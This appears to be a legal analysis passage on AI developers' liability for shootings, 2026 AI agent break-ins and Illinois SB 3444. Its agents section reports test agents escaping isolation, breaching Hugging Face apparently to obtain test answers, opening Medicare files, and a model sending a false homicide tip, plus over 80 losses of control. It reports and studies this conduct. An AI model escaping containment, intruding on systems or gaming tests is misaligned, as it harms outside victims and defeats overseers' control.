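OpenAI concedes nothing like that, but the September plaintiffs accuse it of giving the attacker "substantial assistance and encouragement", according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). This is the language of aiding and abetting, and if the courts apply the standard from *Taamneh*, the plaintiffs will have to show more than that ChatGPT served her as it served everyone else.

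In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. That seems a weak reason to deny all protection, because people plainly read the output for its meaning and a government could censor it for that meaning. But protected speech can still lead to liability, as it did for the radio station. The First Amendment also has little bearing on OpenAI's decision not to contact the police. A duty to report would compel the company to speak, but the law already compels teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse.

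### The duty to warn

American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, so a man who overhears a murder plot in a bar has no duty to report it or warn the victim. The main exceptions arise when the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim.

The most famous exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist in 1969 that he meant to kill a young woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know by professional standards, that a patient poses a serious danger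 of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

California's legislature later limited the rule. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can avoid liability by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

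Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that OpenAI owed a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the attacker. Gebala's lawyers add that OpenAI was practising psychology without a licence, and they cite a July 2025 podcast in which Altman said that young people in particular use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that it should not be held to therapists' duty to warn.

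The missing licence is a good reason not to apply the therapist statute, but it doesn't settle whether a court could find another special relationship. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that a university has a special relationship with its students in the classroom because they depend on it for their safety and it has considerable control over the setting. The university must therefore take reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence there. OpenAI could refuse to serve the attacker, but it had no control over her home, her guns or her school. A therapist also knows a patient in a way that a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot, though this argument is less persuasive once employees have read and discussed someone's messages.

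If a California court finds a special relationship, it must still consider whether policy reasons count against a duty. The factors include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how burdensome it would be to prevent, and whether insurance is available. A court can use these factors to remove a duty that would otherwise exist, but not to create one.

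OpenAI could also argue that there was no identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), officials released a boy who had said that he would kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The California Supreme Court held that the officials had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, partly because warning so many people would have achieved little. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that the attacker sent more than 10,000 messages and that none mentioned the Tumbler Ridge school. The province and the school district put the full chat history at more than 29,000 messages, so the two sides are evidently counting different things. Global News repeats a report that OpenAI banned the first account for discussing an attack on a famous shopping mall. *Thompson* helps OpenAI less if its duty was to call the police, because a call to the police might have protected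 people at the school even though a warning to the mall would not have.

Florida's courts may be less sympathetic to the plaintiffs. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a state appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists, because it thought violence was too hard to predict and confidentiality was too important.

The plaintiffs can avoid having to show a special relationship if OpenAI helped create the danger, because one is required only when a defendant merely failed to stop it. The radio station in *Weirum* had no special relationship with the teenagers or the man they killed. If ChatGPT's answers made the attackers more dangerous, as the plaintiffs allege and will have to prove, OpenAI's position is closer to the station's than to that of the man in the bar.

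### The attacker's crime and the chain of causation

OpenAI could argue that the gunmen's crimes were a superseding cause, as the bombers' crime was in the Oklahoma City case. That argument would hardly excuse a failure to warn, since a warning is meant to prevent such crimes. It is stronger against the claims about ChatGPT's answers, where a court must decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen that the answers would contribute to a shooting.

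When OpenAI closed the account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting in June 2025, it already knew that the man accused of the Florida State attack had used ChatGPT. Gebala's lawyers also cite an explosion in Las Vegas and a school stabbing in Finland. Like the plaintiffs in the fertiliser cases, the Florida plaintiffs have fewer earlier attacks to cite than Gebala's lawyers do.

In the Raine case, OpenAI blamed the boy's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. That defence works less well when the victims are third parties, such as the children at Tumbler Ridge, who had not accepted OpenAI's terms of use or misused ChatGPT.

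The plaintiffs must also prove causation in the ordinary sense, which requires different proof for each claim. For the failure to warn, they must show that the Canadian police would probably have acted on a report in June 2025, and that their action would have prevented an attack eight months later. Officers might have taken away guns or arranged psychiatric care, or they might have visited once and closed the file. OpenAI wants to obtain evidence from police and mental-health workers, which suggests that it will contest this point. For the claims about ChatGPT's design, the plaintiffs must show that the attacker would not have gone ahead if the chatbot had refused to discuss violence or had kept her out after the ban. OpenAI says that use of the account fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The fall suggests that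 she relied on ChatGPT less as the attack approached, but it does not show what effect the earlier conversations had.

If OpenAI is liable, how much of the damages it must pay depends on the state. In California, a careless defendant can owe all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but owes the rest only in proportion to its share of the fault, and juries can assign part of the fault to the criminal. In Florida, the state Supreme Court held in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997) that a business whose poor security let a gunman shoot a customer could not reduce its share by blaming the gunman. The legislature changed that rule for property owners in 2023, but OpenAI is not being sued as one.

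Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million, including $2 million for economic losses, and finds the gunman 80% responsible and OpenAI 20%. Under the Californian rule, OpenAI would owe the $2 million plus a fifth of the other $8 million, for a total of $3.6 million. Under the Florida rule, it would probably owe the whole $10 million, unless another careless party shared the blame. The gunman would almost certainly be unable to pay, so in California the family would not collect the other $6.4 million.

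### Whether it matters that the information was public

OpenAI's defence in Florida is that ChatGPT gave only facts available elsewhere. This bears mainly on causation. If an attacker could have found the same answer with a search engine in a minute, the attack probably did not depend on ChatGPT. The defence also bears on whether OpenAI was careless, since a chatbot that refused to repeat anything in a public library would be hard to make useful.

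But Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT offered companionship to a man who was already obsessed with shootings and emboldened him, which a reference book could not do. It also matters who is asking. Directions to a house are not secret, but it would be careless to give them to a man who has just said that he wants to kill the owner. The strength of the public-information defence therefore depends on what the chat logs show about the user's intentions, and on whether a reasonable developer would have built its system to notice them.

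The defence is weaker still for Tumbler Ridge, because the main accusation there is that OpenAI kept information from the police, and that claim does not depend on what the attacker could have found on the internet.

### When looking for threats creates a duty

OpenAI faces potential liability for the Tumbler Ridge shooting partly because it monitored for dangerous users. Its software flagged the shooter's account and employees reviewed it. The plaintiffs now cite those employees' alleged recommendations as proof that the company knew of the danger. A developer that never scanned its users' conversations could truthfully deny such knowledge. If liability depends on actual knowledge, companies can therefore reduce their legal risk by monitoring users less.

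Congress has dealt with this problem before. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post because it screened its message boards. A competitor that did no screening had escaped liability a few years earlier. Congress wrote Section 230 partly to overturn the Prodigy decision, so that companies could moderate content without becoming liable for whatever they missed.

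Joshi's theory would remove the legal advantage of not reading users' chats, because she says that ChatGPT should have recognised the danger whether or not any employee had read them. It would also push developers to scan everyone's conversations and report doubtful cases. Most of those reports would be wrong because attackers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 500 of whom are planning an attack. If its software flags 90% of the planners and one in 10,000 of everyone else, it will flag 450 planners and about 50,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of the flags will be right. If human reviewers then dismiss 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones, the police will receive about 2,900 reports, of which about 405, or one in seven, will concern a real plan. Human review makes the reports far more useful, but it requires strangers to read the private conversations of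 tens of thousands of innocent people.

Some of those people would be novelists or historians, and others would be unhappy teenagers who needed help more than a visit from armed officers. If users learned that a chatbot might report them, those with violent thoughts might stop confiding in it or switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where nobody could see a warning sign. The dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made a similar prediction about patients and therapists, and there is some evidence that he was right. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in a 2014 paper and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5%. But states that adopted such laws may have differed in other ways, and a chatbot does not treat illness as a therapist does.

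After the shooting, OpenAI promised to improve how it refers threats to the police and detects banned users who return. The federal rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using later improvements like these to prove that a company had been careless, so that companies are not afraid to make them.

Legislators could protect companies that report in good faith, as California protects therapists who notify the intended victim and the police. Another model is the federal law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report what they find but not to search for it. That rule protects privacy, but a company can avoid the duty to report by not looking. Requiring every large developer to search its users' messages would close that gap, but a court might then treat the developers as government agents, subject to the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, and bar prosecutors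 from using what they found.

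## AI agents that entered outside computer systems in 2026

In both shootings a person decided to kill, and the lawsuits are about how much a chatbot's developer contributed. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems without any human intending it. An agent uses an AI model and software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Nobody has reported a death or injury from these break-ins, but they raise the question of who is liable when there is no criminal to blame.

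### What the agents reached

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. Agents running the models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to a complaint California later filed, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents were apparently trying to obtain the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets and compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

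Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Models from Meta and Google also entered outside systems in tests run by Irregular, a security contractor.

In June, an OpenAI agent opened files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The files held non-public statistics, and OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it e-mailed a publicly listed address (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without that e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has notified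 more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. Victims cannot sue over a break-in they never learn about, so liability depends partly on whether the company reports it.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that spread across the internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not meant to damage anything, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the program to enter other people's computers. As far as the public evidence shows, OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack only test systems. Proving recklessness would not be enough, because even the Act's offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access.

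The missing intent cannot come from the agents. Employers are liable for many of their employees' wrongs, but the law does not recognise an AI system as a person who can commit one. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), prefers to call AI a tool and to look at whoever gave it instructions. That is a sensible reason not to blame the software, but it leaves unclear who is responsible when the tool does something nobody told it to do.

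A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), is testing the intent requirement. It sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's hacking law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which would be easier if it could show that the company was practically certain its agents would break out.

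LASST also has to show that it can sue. California's hacking law gives a claim for damages to the owner or lessee of the computer, and Hugging Face has indicated that it will not take legal action (California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026)). LASST is therefore using the state's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. It says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the hack (Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*). In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, provided that the association had not spent the money on the lawsuit itself. Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST is seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's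 agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

Australia's criminal code likewise requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. But prosecutors can prove a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. They would still have to attribute the access to someone acting for OpenAI, which may be just as hard.

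### The developer as operator

Negligence fits better because it does not require intent. The Hugging Face attack was a similar accident to the escaped computer worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagined in 2024. OpenAI trained the models, chose the test and ran the agents, so it has no deployer or user to share the blame. Product liability would help a victim little because OpenAI was using the models internally.

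The dispute would be mainly about whether OpenAI breached its duty of care. LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally restrict hacking and then supervised the agents poorly (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). Switching off the filters has a good reason, because a test with them on may miss what the model can do without them. But then only containment and monitoring protect the public, so a careful company would strengthen both. The attack lasted two and a half days, which is evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

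OpenAI says California is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The other laboratories' incidents may show that OpenAI was at least as careful as its competitors, but a court could still find that it was not careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The court found the tugs unfit for the voyage even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

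Unless courts adopt the proposal to infer fault from a malfunction, a plaintiff would have to identify what OpenAI should have done and show that doing so would have stopped the attack. Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's logs.

### Testing contractors and poorly protected victims

A contractor that carelessly leaves a test environment open to the internet is liable for its own negligence. The developer's liability is less certain, because American law does not usually hold a company liable for an independent contractor's negligence. One exception covers inherently dangerous work, such as demolition, so that a company cannot avoid liability by hiring a smaller firm to do it. No court appears to have decided whether this exception covers testing a model that can hack. Developers have reason to fear that it does, since they know the model best and can usually pay more in damages than the contractor.

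The developer can also be negligent itself, for instance by failing to tell the contractor how capable the model is or by ignoring reports of earlier escapes. Liability for the tests that Irregular ran would therefore depend heavily on who configured the environment, who watched the agents and who could stop them. A contract between a developer and a tester can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it cannot remove an outsider's claim against either.

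Kwon told the Australian hearing that the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. Weak security does not amount to permission to enter a system, but it could reduce the owner's compensation. If an American jury assessed the damage at $1 million and found the owner 20% at fault, the owner would receive $800,000 in most states. People whose data or medical care depended on the system would not normally have their own compensation reduced because its owner was careless.

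Reading public web pages is usually lawful. OpenAI claims that its models reached only public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), but the Medicare statistics were not public.

### Why many victims could not recover their losses

Negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses. A gas well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months from October 2015, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses sued the gas company for lost sales, but in 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The court feared there would be no sensible way to limit who could claim, since the businesses' suppliers had lost money too.

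A break-in by AI agents could produce the same result. Suppose agents disable a hosting company's servers. The company spends $2 million restoring them, and 1,000 of its customers each lose $5,000 in sales. The company might recover its $2 million if the court treats corrupted data as damaged property, which judges disagree about. Its customers would probably recover none of their combined $5 million from the developer.

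The federal hacking statute covers the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring data, and revenue lost because of an interruption. But it requires intent and expressly bars lawsuits over negligently designed software, so victims of an unintended break-in cannot use it to recover for a developer's carelessness. They can sue under negligence law instead, but it excludes most of their losses.

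### Official responses up to December 2026

Governments can act without proving that a particular victim lost money. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, which Chicago had also accused gun makers of creating. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks.

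The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents against the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. That is less than OpenAI was spending each day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour, which it put at more than $500,000 shortly before the Australian hearing, according to Information Age. If the court instead counted each person who received a misleading statement about safety, the maximum for one million people would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The penalties would go to public funds, not Hugging Face, so the court order may matter more.

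Citing the agent incidents, Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party (National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*). The FTC confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September and then sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Ferguson had already warned that developers could be liable for the harm if their security tests lead to attacks (Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic*). The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so it is more likely to issue a binding order. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry can expose documents but cannot award compensation.

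At the Australian hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and said OpenAI should have told the government much sooner. The company said it would welcome compulsory reporting of such incidents, which the government is considering. The government is also examining whether the breach broke Australian law and plans AI legislation for 2027, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By early December, nobody had announced a settlement or penalty over any of the break-ins.

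### How a similar break-in could kill people

To harm hospital patients, agents would have to go beyond reading files and disable or alter something patients depend on, such as blood-test results or drug records. Staff would also have to lack a backup or fail to notice in time. Ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files for payment, has already caused failures of this kind. In 2020 it disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, although the ransom note was addressed to the university. An ambulance took a critically ill woman to another city instead, where she died. Prosecutors concluded that they could not blame the delay for her death, because she would probably have died anyway. After a 2024 attack on a London blood-testing company, a hospital trust found that a long wait for results had contributed to a patient's death.

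These attacks put individual patients at risk, but a mass-casualty event would probably require failures at many hospitals at once, or a long loss of power in dangerous weather. Hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours and nobody is known to have died. In 2021, a winter storm caused days of blackouts in Texas, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Agents with a few hours' access to a power company's computers would therefore be unlikely to cause that many deaths unless they did damage that took days to repair.

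An agent might also cause a death without breaking into a computer system, for example by sending a false report to the police. Engadget reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed an unarmed man after a hoax caller gave the man's address and claimed to have committed a murder there.

If an agent's actions killed a patient, the bar on claims for purely financial loss would no longer protect the developer. The developer also could not argue, as the fertiliser makers did, that a criminal had intervened. The hospital might share the blame for having no backup, but its carelessness would not normally excuse the developer. Causation would be harder to prove, as the Düsseldorf case suggests.

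### What a court can now expect developers to foresee

OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. A plaintiff could quote that statement in a case over a later break-in. The rule that keeps safety improvements out of evidence would not normally cover a company's description of what its models did. Anthropic has also warned potential investors that agents create significant, hard-to-predict legal risks, according to Mediafax.

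OpenAI's knowledge before July 2026 is more open to dispute. The agent had opened the Medicare files by then, but OpenAI did not find out until August, so that breach is better evidence of poor monitoring than of ignored warnings. California's case would be stronger if OpenAI's managers had learned of some of the 80 incidents before the Hugging Face attack.

Under Judge Hellerstein's approach to the September 11 hijackings, a harm is foreseeable if it is of a kind that the precaution was meant to prevent. Developers isolate their tests to keep agents from interfering with other people's computers, including those that run hospitals. This approach would therefore weaken a developer's argument that a hospital shutdown was unforeseeable because no agent is known to have caused one.

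## Illinois Senate Bill 3444: immunity for developers who publish safety reports

The lawsuits over the shootings and the break-ins rest mostly on law that applies to any company. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have exempted developers that had published their safety procedures from liability for the largest disasters their models caused or made possible, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and it stalled in May. In July the state enacted a different law that does not give developers this protection.

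### The models and disasters it covers

Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), protects only companies that train frontier models, not deployers. A model qualifies if training it took more than 10^26 operations or cost more than $100 million in computing.

The bill protects developers from liability for "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have caused or "materially enabled" the harm in one of two ways:

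1. someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. the model acts with no meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence if a person had done the same thing.

### Ninety-nine casualties and one hundred

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent with a fault that its engineers should have noticed. Acting on its own, the agent breaks into several hospitals' systems and alters their drug records, and 99 patients die or are seriously injured. The developer has published the required documents and was careless but not reckless. All 99 victims or their families can sue, but if the same fault seriously injures one more patient, none of the 100 can. If damages average $5 million per victim, the developer could owe $495 million in the first case and nothing in the second.

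The two sides would therefore mainly dispute the number of victims, reversing their usual positions. The developer would want the court to count every broken bone as a serious injury, and the victims would want it to exclude doubtful cases. The bill does not define a serious injury. It also does not require the casualties to come from a single incident, so a court would have to decide whether to add up injuries from separate break-ins by the same model. A victim who sued after 98 casualties might lose the claim if two more people fell ill a year later.

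A gunman's attack falls outside the definition however many people he kills, because a gun is not one of the listed weapons and a human commits the crime. In the earlier example of a man who kills 120 people with a chatbot's help, the developer could be sued under ordinary law if he shot them. If he used nerve gas that the chatbot had materially helped him make, the developer would be immune, but the company that put the chatbot on its website could still be liable. A fertiliser bomb like the one in Oklahoma City would probably not count as a chemical weapon, since it kills by blast rather than poison.

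A developer's liability for a cyberattack also depends on whether a human intervened. The developer can be sued for negligence if a criminal closely directs the model while it attacks a power grid, but is immune if the model attacks the grid by itself, even though no criminal then shares the blame.

### What a developer has to do

The developer must publish a safety and security protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harm, what thresholds it uses, how it reduces the risks, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it will monitor models it runs itself. It must also state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the model, so a developer could meet that requirement by stating they won't. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of these precautions.

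When it releases the model, the developer must publish a transparency report summarising the test results and the steps it took in response. It may remove trade secrets and security details from both documents. It need not publish either if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

The duty to follow the protocol ends at release, so a developer that promised to watch for dangerous users and then carelessly ignored its own alarms would keep its immunity. The victims would have to prove recklessness, which Illinois criminal law defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. They would need evidence of what the developer's staff knew, such as internal messages about the alarms.

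The bill's basic conditions would probably not protect OpenAI from liability for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even if the attack had caused enough harm to qualify. The conditions require a developer to have published a report by the time it releases a model, and when a model escapes during testing, the developer has not yet released it.

A developer that has produced a similar protocol also qualifies if it either agrees to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or gives a federal agency access to its models for testing and lets the government release information about models already on the market. In both cases, the bill does not explicitly require the developer to follow its protocol. A developer that complies with another state's substantially similar law counts as complying with the Illinois one.

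These shortcuts would have given large developers immunity largely for things they were already doing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the European code of practice in 2025, and California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. OpenAI had promoted the idea of counting other governments' rules before. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to California's governor, supported it as a way to satisfy safety rules, not as a defence against victims' claims.

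### OpenAI, Anthropic and the critics

OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports and would have made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. SB 3261 included a finding that public safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, whereas under SB 3444 a developer that had failed to take due care could still have been immune.

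Legal scholars were mostly scathing about the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for companies doing highly dangerous work, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped legislators draft bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI considered the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

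The best argument for the bill is that liability can discourage developers from studying their models' dangers. A company that could not be sued for negligence after a catastrophe would have less to fear from testing its models and publishing the results. But legislators could get much the same benefit, while still allowing victims to sue, by making safety tests inadmissible as evidence or by requiring companies to carry them out, as other states do.

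The immunity begins at 100 casualties, so it covers some harms that a developer could pay for. The $5 billion developer in the earlier example could pay damages of $500 million, a tenth of its assets, and that prospect would give it a reason to be careful. Supporters could also argue that liability does little to make developers careful about a catastrophe that none of them could pay for, and that may be right for damages of $200 billion.

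OpenAI changed its position within weeks. In written testimony in May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer said "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (*Transformer*, reproduced in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on immunity for an endorsement. This explanation is awkward because the bill does not require anyone to publish anything. It only makes publication a condition of immunity, so removing the immunity would leave almost nothing in the bill to support.

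The Senate extended the bill's deadlines several times and returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026). BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, showed no further action as of mid-July. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the legislature's two-year term in January 2027.

### The laws that states have passed

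California's legislature tried a stricter approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes start-ups' objections to an early version, which would have created a new regulator and exposed companies to perjury charges over their predictions of risk. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, denied that it would create broad liability. Legislators removed the regulator and the perjury provision, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

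Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, and Newsom signed it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a threshold of 100 casualties, but amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. The Illinois Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

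Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. The table compares them with the two bills that did not become law. All five use 10^26 operations to identify the models they cover, and the three enacted laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

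| Law or bill | Threshold of harm | Main duties | Maximum penalties | Can victims sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", without a number, or $500 million of damage | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, outside audits | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30%, mainly for violations that cause harm | Not under the bill; other claims remain |
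| California SB 53 (in force January 2026) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Not under the law; other claims remain |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (in force January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Not under the law; other claims remain |
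| Illinois SB 315 (in force January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Similar to the RAISE Act, plus yearly outside audits | $1 million, then $3 million | Not under the law; other claims remain |
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled 2026) | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage | None; publishing earns immunity | None | No, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly or failed the conditions |

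The three enacted laws use the threshold to identify the risks a developer must assess and manage, while SB 3444 uses it to set the point at which victims lose their claims. SB 315's safety duties cover a model that could help someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, and the victims of such an attack could still sue for negligence. Neither Illinois text treats an attack by a human gunman as the kind of catastrophe it covers.

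Illinois is the first of the three states to require outside audits. *Transformer* reported that New York's legislators removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after the industry opposed it. SB 315's framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

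The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at SB 315's $500 million threshold for large developers. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing to train. Under the enacted laws, a developer whose carelessness kills many people therefore has more to fear from the victims' lawsuits than from the fines, which go to the state.

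### Using these laws in a negligence suit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of SB 315 that the Senate passed, creates no private right of action, so a victim cannot sue merely because a developer violated the Act. It also preserves every right and remedy under existing law, so victims keep their negligence claims.

Plaintiffs can probably use a violation of SB 315 as evidence in those claims. In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is evidence of negligence that the defendant can try to rebut. California presumes negligence, and New York generally treats an unexcused breach of a state safety statute as negligence in itself. In all three states, the statute must have been meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. A developer might argue that using SB 315 this way is indirect private enforcement. No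 court has ruled on this, but the clause preserving existing remedies counts against the argument.

The violation must also have contributed to the injury. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test each new model for its ability to help make pathogens. The developer skips the test and releases the model, and someone uses it to start an epidemic. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to follow the framework, and the victims can cite the same failure as evidence of carelessness. They would still have to prove that skipping the test contributed to their injuries. If the developer had instead reported the epidemic to the state a day late, that violation would do little to support the claims of people who were already ill.

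A developer can also cite its compliance as evidence of care, but this should carry less weight than compliance with a detailed engineering rule, because each company writes its own framework. Compliance shows that the developer did what it promised, which may not have been enough. The Illinois auditors check whether a developer has met the law's requirements and followed its framework, but the law does not require them to judge whether the model is safe to release.

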